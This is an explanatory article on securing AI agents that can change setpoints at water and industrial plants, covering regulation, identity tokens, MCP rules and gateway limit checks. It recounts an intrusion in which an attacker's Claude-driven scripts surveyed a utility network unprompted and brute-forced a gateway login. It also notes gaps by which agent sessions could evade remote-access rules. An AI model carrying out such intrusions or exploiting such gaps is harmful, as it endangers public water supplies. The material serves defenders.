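Electricity companies on the North American grid must follow security standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes these standards for the high-voltage grid, and in the US the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. One of them, CIP-005, covers the electronic perimeter around important control systems.

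Requirement 2.1 of the present version (reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CIP-005-7 2.1*) covers "interactive remote access". A company must route this access through an intermediate system, in effect a jump host, so that the remote computer never connects directly to the protected equipment. According to Ferris (2025), in *CIP-005-7 R2 & R3*, a presentation for the Texas body that monitors compliance, encryption must also end at the intermediate system, and users must pass multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

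Whether an AI agent has to use it depends on the definition of interactive remote access. NERC's *CIP Definitions* (2024) gives both the current definition and its replacement. The current one covers user-initiated access "by a person" from outside the protected network and excludes "system-to-system process communications". Both phrases already appear in NERC's *CIP V5 Definitions* (2012), so they were not written with LLM agents in mind.

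The replacement broadens the definition in some respects, for example to cover the interfaces administrators use to manage virtual machines. But it still requires a person and excludes communication between systems. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved the revised definitions on 19 March, together with a new version of CIP-005. The new standards take effect on 1 July 2028, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026), and companies may adopt them earlier.

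Read literally, neither definition covers a session that an agent opens on its own schedule. This is less clear if an engineer tells an agent to log in to a substation and check a fault, because the engineer has arguably initiated the access and used the agent as a tool. NERC's definitions don't mention agents, so companies and auditors could reasonably disagree.

Both definitions also leave out access that starts inside the company's protected network. A company could therefore avoid the intermediate system by moving its agent closer to the equipment, which is the opposite of what CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend.

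An audit may catch some of these sessions anyway. ReliabilityFirst's *Remote Access Advanced Topics* (2019), written for an earlier version of the standard, explains that auditors cannot determine which software started a session, so they look instead for firewall rules that allow protocols capable of interactive use from any source other than an intermediate system. An agent operating a remote desktop would use such a protocol, but one sending commands through a programming interface might not.

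Companies must also be able to detect and disconnect a vendor's active remote sessions. Ferris shows this requirement applying to a vendor's "user or system", so it covers agents that vendors operate. It lets a company stop a vendor's agent after noticing a problem, but doesn't make the agent submit each command for checking. A company that wants its agents to go through an intermediate system can require that itself, without waiting for NERC to settle the definition.

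### The intrusion at a Mexican water utility

A plant's office network can be hostile even when the owner has no agent. *AI in the Breach*, published in May 2026 by the industrial security company Dragos, describes an attack on the water and drainage utility that serves metropolitan Monterrey. The attack was part of a wider campaign against Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. Another security company, Gambit Security, recovered the attacker's materials, and Dragos analysed more than 350 of them, mostly malicious scripts written by AI.

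Anthropic's Claude planned much of the unknown attacker's intrusion and wrote and ran the attack software, while OpenAI's GPT models processed the stolen data and produced reports in Spanish. After the attacker entered the utility's office network in January, Claude surveyed the network and found a server running vNode, a product that passes data between plant equipment and office systems. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), a summary for the water sector, adds that the attacker had not explicitly asked Claude to look for plant systems.

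Claude identified the server as a likely route to the plant and found that its web page required only a single password. It studied the vendor's documentation, assembled a list of default passwords and others specific to the utility, and tried them in a large automated attack on the login, but none worked. Dragos found no further evidence that the attacker had breached the plant's systems.

The attacker got deep into the office network and could reach the vNode login page from there, so network separation had not blocked the route to that page. The attacker failed to guess the password and apparently got no further. Whatever lay between the server and the pumps was therefore never tested, and we cannot infer from the failed guesses how far a correct one would have led.

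The attacker's motives are also uncertain. Dragos found no sign that the attacker had set out to reach industrial equipment, and someone with that aim might have kept trying. The recovered scripts are good evidence of what the AI tools attempted, but an intrusion could have left no trace in them. A single case without a comparison can't show how often separation stops attackers.

The case is stronger evidence that AI can help an attacker find such systems quickly. Dragos reports that Claude recognised the server's importance within hours of gaining access to the office network, although the attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems. A waterworks that puts a gateway in its DMZ should expect intruders to find it just as quickly, and a single password would be poor protection for the gateway's login page.

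Dragos concludes that prevention alone is becoming less effective and that owners also need to monitor their plant networks. Dragos sells such monitoring, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the advice is sensible for a plant whose network boundary depends on one password.

### Isolation without credential control

If an agent only receives data through a diode, nothing outside can reach the plant through that connection, which removes most of the danger of storing plant passwords with the agent. A thief who copies a SCADA password from the agent's settings file can't use it from the office. A contractor who copied it could still use it on a later visit to the works, so there is no good reason to store it there.

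The argument fails once the agent has write-back, because its commands then have a path into the plant. A basic firewall checks only the source, destination and protocol of traffic, so it can't distinguish a setpoint of 0.1 mg/L from one of 1.2 mg/L. If the agent has a SCADA login and the firewall lets it connect, either change goes through. An owner could install a firewall that also checks the value, but it would then be doing part of the gateway's job.

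Plants are often less isolated than their owners believe. The NCSC gives the example of an unsecured radio link that is missing from the plant's network diagrams, and vendors' equipment may have undocumented cloud connections. Once inside, attackers commonly use stolen credentials to move from one machine to the next. An intruder who got in through a forgotten radio link could use a standing SCADA password on an agent's computer to reach the plant's chlorine pump.

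Even perfect network isolation would not control an agent that runs inside the plant. Suppose the waterworks installs a model on a control-room server with no outside connection. A contractor's report brought in on a USB stick can still contain a false instruction, and the agent can still misplace a decimal point. If the agent has a SCADA login, the firewall does not block its commands, because the agent and the SCADA server are on the same side of it.

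Network separation has to protect equipment that credential controls can't. Many older PLCs accept commands from any computer that can reach them, so withholding a password from the agent achieves little. At a plant with such PLCs, the lack of a network route may be the only thing preventing the agent from operating a pump.

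## Agent identity and short-lived credentials

Even when the agent can reach the plant only through the gateway, the gateway has to establish which program sent each request and on whose authority. It can't establish either from a shared password. *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post from August 2026, reports that people commonly share their own passwords with agents to get them working. If the waterworks operator does this, the plant's logs will attribute every change the agent makes to the operator. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the identity of the person or system operating it.

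Most methods for doing this come from OAuth, a family of standards that lets a program act for a person at another service without learning the person's password. The Internet Engineering Task Force publishes these standards in numbered documents called RFCs. An owner can use OAuth to give the agent a token that covers one task, lasts a few minutes and works only at the gateway.

### An identity for the running program

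The identity belongs to the program surrounding the model. A password in its settings file would be a standing credential, and encrypting the file would only create another key to store somewhere. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) avoids this starting secret by relying on what the computer itself can report about the program. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, list SPIFFE and the software that implements it, SPIRE, as one way to identify agents. At the waterworks it could run as follows:

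1. An administrator registers the agent by specifying its server, its user account and the location of its program file. The administrator also gives it a name, `spiffe://waterworks.example/dosing-agent`.
2. The server proves its own identity to SPIRE, for example with a key built into a security chip.
3. The agent's program starts and requests an identity from a helper program on the same server, without presenting a password.
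4. The helper checks with the operating system which program is making the request, and compares the answer with the registration.
5. If they match, the helper gives the program a private key and a certificate containing the agent's name. The certificate typically lasts about an hour, and the helper supplies a new one before it expires.

Many agents can run commands on their own server. If the registration specifies only the user account, any command the agent runs under that account can obtain the same identity, which an attacker could exploit with a prompt injection. Also registering the program file, or a fingerprint of its code, makes this harder.

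ASD's ACSC and its partners also want agents to prove that they are running unmodified code. They recommend keeping a registry of approved agents and denying access to any agent or key that isn't in it. The owner would regularly compare the registry with the agents actually running.

A certificate identifies the program that is running but doesn't show what that program has read. The gateway can use the name in the certificate to look up what the agent may do and to keep an accurate log, but not to determine whether a request is sensible.

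### Exchanging two tokens for one

Suppose the operator logs in before a storm and asks the agent to raise the chlorine setpoint. The login service gives the agent's program a token that identifies the operator. If the program simply forwarded this token, the gateway would have no way to tell the agent from the operator, and the agent would have all the operator's rights there. RFC 8693, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020), provides a way to trade the token for a narrower one. The trade takes place at a token service, which OAuth documents call an authorisation server:

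1. The agent's program sends the token service the operator's token and its own identity, which SPIFFE can also supply as a token.
2. It names the gateway as the service where it will use the new token, in a field that RFC 8707 defines.
3. It describes the permission it needs, in a format from RFC 9396.
4. The token service verifies both tokens. It then checks whether this operator may change the chlorine setpoint, and whether this agent may do so on the operator's behalf.
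5. It issues a new token that expires in five minutes, and signs it with a private key so that the gateway can detect any alteration.

RFC 8693, the standard for OAuth token exchange, allows impersonation or delegation. In impersonation, the new token identifies only the operator, so the logs can't show whether the operator or the agent acted, as with a shared password. A plant owner should choose delegation, in which the token identifies both.

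The third step improves on ordinary OAuth permissions, called scopes, which are short labels such as `setpoint:write` that might cover every setpoint in the plant. Under RFC 9396, the program can request a particular action on a particular setpoint, and the owner can add fields for the plant's own needs, such as the exact value of 1.2 mg/L. A token limited to that value is almost useless to a thief, but the agent needs a new one if the forecast changes.

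This exchange prevents one form of the confused deputy problem, because the token service refuses a contractor who has no right to change the setpoint. It may not stop a false instruction in a report that the operator asks the agent to summarise, because the operator has that right and the token service may issue the token.

The owner can close this gap by having an ordinary program, rather than the model, decide which permission to request. If the operator presses a button for summaries, that program requests a read-only token. The model can still produce a call to change the setpoint, but it has no token for the change.

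Scheduled work is harder to fit into this scheme because an agent that checks the chlorine at 3 a.m. has no operator logged in to supply the first token. The agent could store a refresh token, which lets it obtain new tokens without another login. But a refresh token that lasts for months is itself a standing credential, even if every token it produces expires in five minutes. It is safer for the agent to run scheduled checks under its own name, with permission only to read and recommend.

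### A decoded example

Token services commonly issue JSON Web Tokens, which have a header, a set of contents and a signature. The contents are encoded but usually not encrypted, so anyone who obtains the token can read them. The token for the storm might contain the following, with two long values shortened:

```json
{
  "iss": "urn:example:waterworks:token-service",
  "sub": "operator-17",
  "act": {
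    "sub": "spiffe://waterworks.example/dosing-agent"
  },
  "aud": "urn:example:waterworks:gateway",
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "setpoint_change",
      "actions": ["write"],
      "identifier": "chlorine-setpoint"
    }
  ],
  "cnf": { "x5t#S256": "q8Zt...7hM" },
  "iat": 1791813600,
  "exp": 1791813900,
  "jti": "5f2c...91"
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `iss` | The token service that issued the token |
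| `sub` | The operator whose authority the agent is using |
| `act` | The agent making the request |
| `aud` | The audience, meaning the one service that should accept the token |
| `authorization_details` | The permitted action and the setpoint it applies to |
| `cnf` | A fingerprint of the agent's certificate |
| `iat` and `exp` | The times of issue and expiry in seconds since the start of 1970, here 14:00 and 14:05 UTC on 12 October 2026 |
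| `jti` | A unique identifier, which the gateway can record so that it refuses a second use |

The gateway checks the signature with the token service's public key, then checks the other fields. It doesn't have to contact the token service for each request, but this means it won't receive permission changes while a token is still valid. The gateway therefore also has to check its own current rules every time.

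Expiry depends on accurate clocks. A gateway whose clock is six minutes fast will reject every five-minute token as expired, and one whose clock is six minutes slow will accept tokens for six minutes after they expire.

The scheme also depends on the token service's private key. A thief with that key can create a validly signed token that names any operator and any setpoint. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes a case, cited by NIST, in which foreign attackers used a stolen commercial signing key to forge tokens for US government e-mail accounts and took more than 60,000 e-mails from one agency. The final guidance, which NIST and CISA released in September 2026, covers protecting and restricting such keys, as well as token lifetimes, revocation and reuse of stolen tokens. An owner who adopts short-lived tokens must still protect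 this long-lived key, but can keep it far from the agent.

### Binding the token to its holder

An ordinary OAuth token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who presents it. NIST warns that people often leave tokens and keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. If the storm token were a bearer token, anyone who found it in a log at 14:02 would have three minutes to use it.

The `cnf` field prevents this by tying the token to the agent's private key. RFC 8705 does so with mutual TLS. TLS encrypts web connections, and normally only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, the agent's program also presents one and proves that it holds the matching private key. The gateway compares the certificate's fingerprint with the one in the token, so a thief who has the token but not the key can't use it.

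RFC 9449 defines an alternative called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession). For each request, the agent's program signs a short statement containing the time, the type of request, the gateway's address and a fingerprint of the token. The gateway checks the signature against the key named in the token. Someone who steals the token can't sign a new statement without the private key, and a copied statement soon expires.

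Mutual TLS suits the waterworks because the agent already has a certificate, and ASD's ACSC recommends it for all calls between agents and services. But some firewalls end the agent's connection so they can decrypt and inspect the traffic, and the gateway then no longer receives the agent's certificate directly. DPoP still works because its signed statement is part of the request.

Neither method helps once an attacker controls the agent's server. The attacker can use the private key there, or wait for the agent's program to obtain a token and send a request through that program. Binding protects against the use of a copied token, which is the more common danger with logs and settings files.

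### The device password and the vault

The SCADA server at the waterworks still requires a password before it changes a setpoint. This password is separate from the agent's token, which the gateway accepts but never forwards. Many PLCs couldn't check a token anyway. The password stays in a credential vault, a protected store that releases secrets to the gateway but never to the agent.

When the gateway approves the storm request, it gets the password from the vault, logs in to SCADA, makes the change and closes the session. It returns only the result to the agent, such as "setpoint now 1.2 mg/L". A person who steals the agent's token can't use it to log in to SCADA. The agent can't reveal the password either, because the password is never in its context, the text the model is working from.

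A failed login can put the password in the agent's context, because some software returns an error message that includes the password and other connection details. If the gateway passed that message on, the agent's program would add it to the context and send it to the model again at each later step, possibly on another company's servers. The message might also end up in the agent's logs. The gateway should therefore write its own error messages, such as "SCADA unavailable", and withhold the originals from the agent.

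Some vaults can instead lend a password to a program for the length of a task. This is risky when the program is an agent, because the password keeps working until the vault changes it on the device. Changing it automatically is easy for a database but may be impractical for a PLC. Until then, the agent can send any command the password allows, without the gateway checking it.

Software companies have proposed similar designs for office work. Obot's *MCP Token Security* describes an agent that holds a token for a central gateway, while the real credentials stay behind the gateway. An owner can cut off the agent's access to every connected service by revoking that one token. Project Navi LLC, responding to NIST's concept paper, proposed separate containers for an untrusted software-development agent, a hardened broker and a privileged program that carries out the work. These correspond to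 the waterworks agent, the gateway's checks and the part of the gateway inside the plant.

### How much exposure the tokens remove

The owner can roughly estimate the gain from replacing a password on the agent's server with tokens, starting with the password's exposure. Suppose the password lasts a year and allows writes to 400 points, where a point is one value such as a setpoint or an alarm threshold. A thief could steal a working password at any time in those 8,760 hours, so the exposure is 400 × 8,760, or 3,504,000 point-hours.

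Suppose the agent instead uses twelve five-minute tokens a day, each for one point. The tokens are valid for a total of one hour a day, or 365 point-hours a year, which is a 9,600-fold reduction. The table shows the effect of limiting the points separately from the effect of limiting the time.

| Credential the agent holds | Points | Hours valid per year | Point-hours | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
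| Yearly password | 400 | 8,760 | 3,504,000 | None |
| Twelve five-minute tokens a day for all points | 400 | 365 | 146,000 | 24-fold |
| Yearly password for one point | 1 | 8,760 | 8,760 | 400-fold |
| 144 five-minute tokens a day for one point | 1 | 4,380 | 4,380 | 800-fold |
| Twelve five-minute tokens a day for one point | 1 | 365 | 365 | 9,600-fold |

Most of the reduction comes from limiting the token to one point. Short-lived tokens that cover the whole plant give only a 24-fold reduction. Frequent use also reduces the benefit, because an agent that obtains a token every ten minutes holds a valid one half the time.

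The calculation measures exposure to theft but not misuse while a token is valid. Software can send thousands of requests in five minutes unless the gateway limits them.

The figures also weight all points equally, although the chlorine setpoint matters far more than a lighting timer. They hold only if a thief who gets one token can't obtain another, but a thief who controls the agent's server can. They also leave out the vault, where the SCADA password remains valid all year. The 9,600-fold reduction therefore applies only to credentials that someone might copy from the agent, and does not measure the reduction in risk to the town's water.

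### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Developers often connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for listing and calling tools. The agent's program contains an MCP client, and each set of tools has an MCP server. The waterworks gateway could be one of these servers. According to WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, the 28 July 2026 revision of MCP was current in September.

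The rules are in the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), which makes authorisation optional. Where developers support it over HTTP, the protocol that web traffic uses, they should follow these rules:

- The client must name the server it intends to use whenever it requests a token, as RFC 8707 specifies.
- The client must send the token with every request, and must not put it in the web address.
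- The server must confirm that the token was meant for it, and must reject invalid or expired tokens.

The companion *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) adds that token services should issue short-lived tokens.

Naming the server in the token request protects against impostors. den.dev's *Update To MCP Authorization Spec* describes someone who searches the web for an MCP server to manage travel plans and lands on a page that only looks legitimate. If the client sent that server a general-purpose token, the impostor could use it at the real service. The real service would reject a token whose audience was the impostor's address. This protection works only if the token service supports the field naming the server, which the client must send even if the service doesn't support it.

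MCP also forbids token passthrough, in which a server accepts a token meant for another service and forwards it. Servers "MUST NOT accept or transit any other tokens". If the waterworks gateway used passthrough, the agent would hold a token that SCADA accepted, and if it found a route to SCADA, it could bypass the gateway's limits.

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives further reasons for the ban. A server that forwards tokens may be unable to tell its clients apart, and the logs of the service behind it may show the wrong source for a request. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who takes over one could also reach the others. MCP requires a separate token for any service behind the server.

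This leaves the last step to the developer. In *MCP's Identity Crisis* (2025), the blogger peteski22 complained that the June 2025 revision banned passthrough without defining a standard way for a server to log in to the services behind it, and that even official implementations couldn't follow the advice. Under the July 2026 revision, the server may act as an OAuth client to those services. This helps little when a SCADA server accepts only a password, so the plant owner still has to provide the vault.

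A product can follow the MCP specification and still lack some of the protections described above. The specification lists RFC 8707 among its standards, but not token exchange, detailed authorisation requests, DPoP or mutual TLS binding. Its example request uses a bearer token. A plant owner who wants the other protections has to ask for them separately.

Two parts of the specification could bring back standing credentials. The first covers MCP servers that run on the agent's computer and exchange text with it directly instead of over HTTP. These servers are supposed to take credentials from their environment, which usually means settings on that computer. If an engineer installed a PLC connector this way, the PLC password would be on the agent's machine, where an agent that can run commands might read it. The gateway should therefore run on a separate machine and accept requests over HTTP.

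Step-up authorisation lets a client request more permissions when a server refuses a call. The client should request its earlier permissions again along with the new ones. The Agentic AI Foundation presents this as useful for long tasks that need more access as they proceed. But an agent that reads the residual, changes a setpoint and then adjusts an alarm would end up with a token for all three. A plant's token service should refuse to combine these permissions and should issue a fresh token for each change.

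A different MCP feature, elicitation, lets a server request more information from the user during a task. NIST warns that someone could use it to obtain passwords, and notes that MCP's guidance is not to request sensitive information this way. An operator who enters the SCADA password in response to such a request removes the separation the vault provides, even if the owner built the vault carefully.

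### Where NIST's work stands

NIST had not published a tested design for agent identity by mid-November 2026. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) began with the February concept paper and took comments until 2 April. In the paper, the NCCoE asked how to apply existing identity standards to agents, including how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. Least privilege is easier to set for a dosing agent than for a general office assistant, since the owner can list the few setpoints the dosing agent might change.

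Booth and colleagues suggested three possible uses for a demonstration: helping office staff, analysing security information, and developing software. None involves industrial equipment. They postponed work on agents from untrusted outside sources, so the first results may not help a waterworks whose pump supplier wants to connect its own agent.

On 27 October, Booth (2026) and colleagues from NIST and the research organisation MITRE published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that more than 600 responses to the concept paper helped to shape them. The principles call for each agent to have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal and temporary access and a record of its actions that it can't alter.

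NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle, though its August post said organisations can already issue narrowly scoped tokens restricted to one audience. The individual pieces exist, but a plant owner has to combine them without a worked example from NIST.

In November, the NCCoE was still inviting comments on the web page for its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* project and had released a summary of those received. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term a September executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.) It had not yet released a draft project description. NIST eventually plans to produce a practice guide using commercial products in its own laboratories, which could show whether the pieces work together, though the project so far covers only office systems.

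## How a gateway turns a request into a command

Once the gateway has verified a token, it still has to decide whether the requested change is safe at that moment, and then make the change itself. Suppose the waterworks has cleaned its pipes and now runs at a lower chlorine setpoint of 0.8 mg/L. The forecast shows heavy rain, and the agent sends this request for 0.9:

```json
{
  "request_id": "r-4471",
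  "operation": "set_chlorine_setpoint",
  "value": "0.90",
  "unit": "mg/L",
  "current_value": "0.80",
  "reason": "Heavy rain forecast for 18:00"
}
```

This is a typed request, which means the gateway's developers have defined which fields it may contain and what kind of value each field takes. The gateway then follows nine steps:

```text
handle(message, token):
  1  request = parse(message)
  2  caller  = verify(token)
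  3  ruling  = policy(caller, request)   # refuse, allow, or ask an operator
  4  check(request, limits, plant_state())
  5  if ruling is "ask": wait for approval, at most 10 minutes
     lock the setpoint
  6    repeat 3 and 4 with current rules and fresh readings
  7    write(address_of(request.operation), request.value, device_credential)
  8    result = read the setpoint back
     unlock the setpoint
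  9  log the outcome and return it to the agent
```

If any of the first six steps fails, the gateway logs a refusal and writes nothing. The first five steps can run in the DMZ. Steps 6 to 8 belong in the part of the gateway inside the plant, next to the SCADA server.

### The request, the token and the policy

In step 1 the gateway rejects any request that doesn't match the definition, such as one with an unknown operation, a missing unit or an extra field. Small mistakes here can defeat the later checks. For example, many programs represent a failed calculation as NaN ("not a number"), and every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false. A gateway that rejects a value only if it is above the maximum or below the minimum would therefore accept NaN as a chlorine setpoint.

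In step 2 the gateway checks the token's signature and fields, and refuses the request if any check fails. A five-minute token can expire while the operator is still deciding whether to approve the request. The gateway can therefore treat the token as proof of who sent the request and when, and rely on step 6 to detect any permission withdrawn in the meantime.

In step 3 the gateway checks the request against the owner's policy and then refuses it, allows it or sends it to an operator. ASD's ACSC and its partners want the system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval, so the request has no field where the agent could mark approval as unnecessary. The gateway stores the agent's stated reason but doesn't use it to make decisions, since the model may have copied it from a stranger's document.

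### Limits on the value, the step and the total

Step 4 starts with fixed limits. The owner of the waterworks has set these (all the figures are invented):

- The setpoint must stay between 0.5 and 1.5 mg/L.
- One request may change it by at most 0.1.
- All changes in any 60 minutes may add up to at most 0.2.

The table follows an agent that learns these limits by trial and error.

| Time | Setpoint before | Requested | Result | Reason |
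|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 0.8 | 4.0 | Refused | Above 1.5 |
| 14:01 | 0.8 | 1.2 | Refused | The step would be 0.4 |
| 14:02 | 0.8 | 0.9 | Written | Total for the past hour: 0.1 |
| 14:03 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Written | Total for the past hour: 0.2 |
| 14:04 | 1.0 | 1.1 | Refused | The total would be 0.3 |
| 15:02 | 1.0 | 1.1 | Written | The 14:02 change no longer counts |

The requested 4.0 mg/L is below WHO's ceiling of 5 mg/L, so a gateway that checked against only the general health limit would have accepted it. The owner needs limits that fit the particular plant.

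Without the hourly limit, the agent could send seven requests in a second, each raising the setpoint by 0.1, and take it from 0.8 to 1.5. The limit allows two steps at the start and two more after each full hour, so seven steps take at least $\lceil 7/2 \rceil - 1 = 3$ hours. In the table, the setpoint can't reach 1.5 before 17:02.

The gateway has to count the agent's steps over the past 60 minutes. If the count restarted on the hour, the agent could make two steps at 14:59 and two more at 15:00, a change of 0.4 within a minute. The seven steps would then take only two hours and one minute.

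Rounding errors can also make a gateway refuse a permitted step. Most programming languages store decimals in binary by default, so 1.1 − 1.0 comes out slightly larger than 0.1. If the largest permitted step is 0.1, a gateway using these decimals would refuse a change from 1.0 to 1.1. It can avoid this by calculating in whole hundredths, where the step is exactly 110 − 100 = 10.

The total should count falls as well as rises, so that an agent switching between 0.8 and 0.9 can make only two changes an hour. The drawback is that an agent that has just made two steps up can't reverse them for an hour, even if the forecast improves. An operator can still reverse them in SCADA.

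The hourly limit is most useful when the process delay is under an hour. If an attacker uses the agent to lower the setpoint, it can fall to 0.6 immediately, but the final step to 0.5 has to wait an hour. Water with the lower dose reaches the analyser after 30 minutes, so the operator has about half an hour to notice before that step.

Michael Hoffman recommends much the same limits in a 2026 survey report on AI threats to plants from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) gives his list. He would check setpoints from an AI system against equipment specifications, as control systems already do with operators' input, and add these checks between the AI and the controller:

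- reject values outside equipment limits;
- cap how fast values can change;
- flag anything outside the normal operating range;
- require a person to sign off on safety-related changes.

The third check adds a softer limit inside the hard one. If the waterworks normally runs between 0.7 and 1.0, the gateway could refer a request for 1.1 to an operator and refuse 1.6 outright.

Many plants may have no such checks because their owners don't know they need them. In the survey, 26% of operational AI deployments could write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection. Respondents were unsure about another 26%. Hoffman found that none of the three parties involved (the AI supplier, the cloud host and the automation vendor) documents whether their combined system can send commands. The survey results are self-reported, and SANS Institute announced them together with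 OPSWAT, which sells plant security products. The survey did not test whether the recommended checks work.

A trial in South Korea tested similar limits on real equipment. *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) describes how LLM agents changed setpoints on a test plant that dries and cools air for industrial dry rooms. Every command went through software that first checked whether the run allowed changes to that setpoint, then whether the value was in range, then whether a person had recently made a change, and finally whether the request stayed within limits on the size of each step, the hourly change, the cumulative change and the time between changes.

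Over 14 runs, the software rejected 25 of 61 commands. Fifteen of these named a setpoint that the run did not allow, nine exceeded the cumulative limit and one exceeded the step limit. The agents still brought the temperature or dew point into its target band in 12 of the 14 runs.

The refusal rate overstates how badly the agents behaved, because Joo and Kim had not told them which setpoint they could use or what its limits were. The agents had to find out from refusals. Eleven of the commands were for the chilled-water setpoint. The plant's operating notes advise adjusting it together with another setpoint, which the agents were allowed to change in some runs. A layer that enforces least privilege will refuse some sensible requests along with the dangerous ones.

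The limits also reduced what the agents could achieve. In the temperature task, the agent had to warm a room by 0.6 °C, but the cumulative limit allowed a rise of only about 0.5 °C. That was enough to enter the target band, which started at a rise of 0.3 °C. Tight limits are likely to make some tasks take longer or fall short.

### The state of the plant

A value can be within every fixed limit and still be wrong for the plant's current state. Suppose the dosing pump can deliver at most 120 grams of chlorine an hour. If the river water consumes 0.8 mg/L and the flow is 50 cubic metres an hour, a setpoint of 1.5 mg/L requires (1.5 + 0.8) × 50 = 115 grams an hour. If the flow rises to 60 cubic metres an hour, it requires 138 grams. The PLC would then run the pump at full speed and still miss the setpoint. The gateway can do this calculation before it accepts the request.

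The gateway should also refuse a request if the analyser is out of service, if the latest reading is old or missing, or if an operator has changed the setpoint by hand in the past hour. The last rule keeps the agent from undoing an operator's recent decision. Joo and Kim's software included such a rule, but nobody changed the plant by hand during their runs, so the rule never took effect.

Commands that are ordinary on their own can combine to put a plant in a dangerous state. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes an attack on an Israeli food producer in which an intruder switched valves in a refrigeration system to manual and fixed them open. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. A range check on each valve would have allowed the commands,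 because "open" is a normal position. A gateway could block commands that hold those valves open while the compressors run, but someone who understands refrigeration has to write that rule.

*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes the same gap in a laboratory where an agent controls a machine that coats mirrors with thin layers of material. The agent has no safety logic, so the software that runs the machine enforces the limits. That software has no model of the coating process, so it can keep the machine within bounds but cannot predict whether the mirror will be any good. It also does not enforce some of the laboratory's rules, including how fast the power may rise. No one had tested the software against deliberate attempts to break it.

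The gateway depends on its instruments too. If the analyser sticks at 0.8, every check that uses its reading will pass even if the real residual falls. The gateway can compare the reading with the pump speed and the flow, and refuse changes when the three are inconsistent.

### Changes between approval and execution

An operator may take several minutes to approve a request, and conditions in the plant can change in that time. Suppose the agent asks at 14:00 to lower the setpoint from 0.8 to 0.7. With 30 minutes of contact time, the residual multiplied by the time would be 21, above the 15 that WHO's minimums give. At 14:05 someone starts a second river pump, which doubles the flow and cuts the contact time to 15 minutes. At 14:08 the operator, still looking at the 14:00 figures, approves the request, even though the product would now be 10.5, which is below the minimum.

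In step 6 the gateway reads the flow again and refuses. It should also raise an alarm, because even the existing setpoint of 0.8 now gives only 12.

The operator approved a change from 0.8 to 0.7, but the setpoint may no longer be 0.8. If another operator raised it to 1.1 at 14:05, writing 0.7 would cut it by 0.4 instead of 0.1. The gateway therefore compares the request's `current_value` field with the real setpoint and refuses the request if they differ.

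Programmers call this kind of fault "time of check to time of use". A program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program acts on the old result. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 office-agent tasks, such as banking and travel booking, and judged that 56 could contain the fault. In one set of tests, an average of 1.70 seconds passed between an agent's check and the action that depended on it. Combining the two into one tool that ran without going back to the model cut the gap to 0.07 seconds. The gateway likewise combines the last check and the write in steps 6 and 7.

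There is little research on this problem in agents. A review of security research on coding agents, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), found only two papers on it. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) covers web pages that change after an agent chooses what to click but before the click takes effect. The tests in this research involve office software and browsers, where the gap lasts seconds. Human approval at a plant can extend the gap to minutes, which makes the second check more important.

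Even after the second check, an operator at the SCADA screen can still change the setpoint in the fraction of a second before the write, because the gateway's lock only holds back other agents' requests. Some control systems have no command for "change this only if it is still 0.8", so the gateway can't fully prevent this on those systems.

Approvals also need an expiry time. If the connection between the DMZ and the plant fails for two hours, an approved change might still be waiting when the connection returns. The gateway should discard that change, because the conditions that made it sensible may no longer hold.

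### Writing the value and reading it back

The agent doesn't supply the address where the chlorine setpoint is stored, so in step 7 the gateway looks it up and writes the new value there, using the SCADA password from the vault.

The connection may drop after the gateway sends the command but before it receives confirmation that the setpoint changed. The gateway should then read the setpoint before trying again. The risk of carrying out a command twice is one reason for the request to contain the new value itself. If the setpoint starts at 0.8, carrying out "raise by 0.1" twice would produce 1.0 instead of 0.9, while writing 0.9 twice does no harm.

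Step 8 can reveal that the write failed, that the PLC applied its own limit, or that someone else changed the value at the same moment. If the result is wrong, the gateway should alert the operator and stop. If it kept rewriting its value, it could override the changes of an operator who was trying to correct a problem.

Reading back the correct value does not prove that a command took effect. Suppose an engineer has reprogrammed the PLC and moved the chlorine setpoint to a different address. The gateway writes 0.9 to the old address and reads 0.9 back, but the pump speed doesn't change. To detect this fault, the gateway has to check that the pump speed responds and, half an hour later, that the chlorine residual does too.

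### The command log

The gateway should write a log entry just before it sends the command and another once it has read the value back. If it crashes in between, the first entry warns investigators that the setpoint may have changed. A useful record contains:

- the request, the agent, and the operator or task behind it;
- the rules and plant readings that the gateway used, and its decision;
- who approved the request and when;
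- the setpoint before and after, with the time of the write.

The log should include refusals, which ASD's ACSC advises organisations to review as a priority. In the Korean trial, a run ended after five refusals in a row. This happened once, when an agent kept requesting changes after reaching the cumulative limit.

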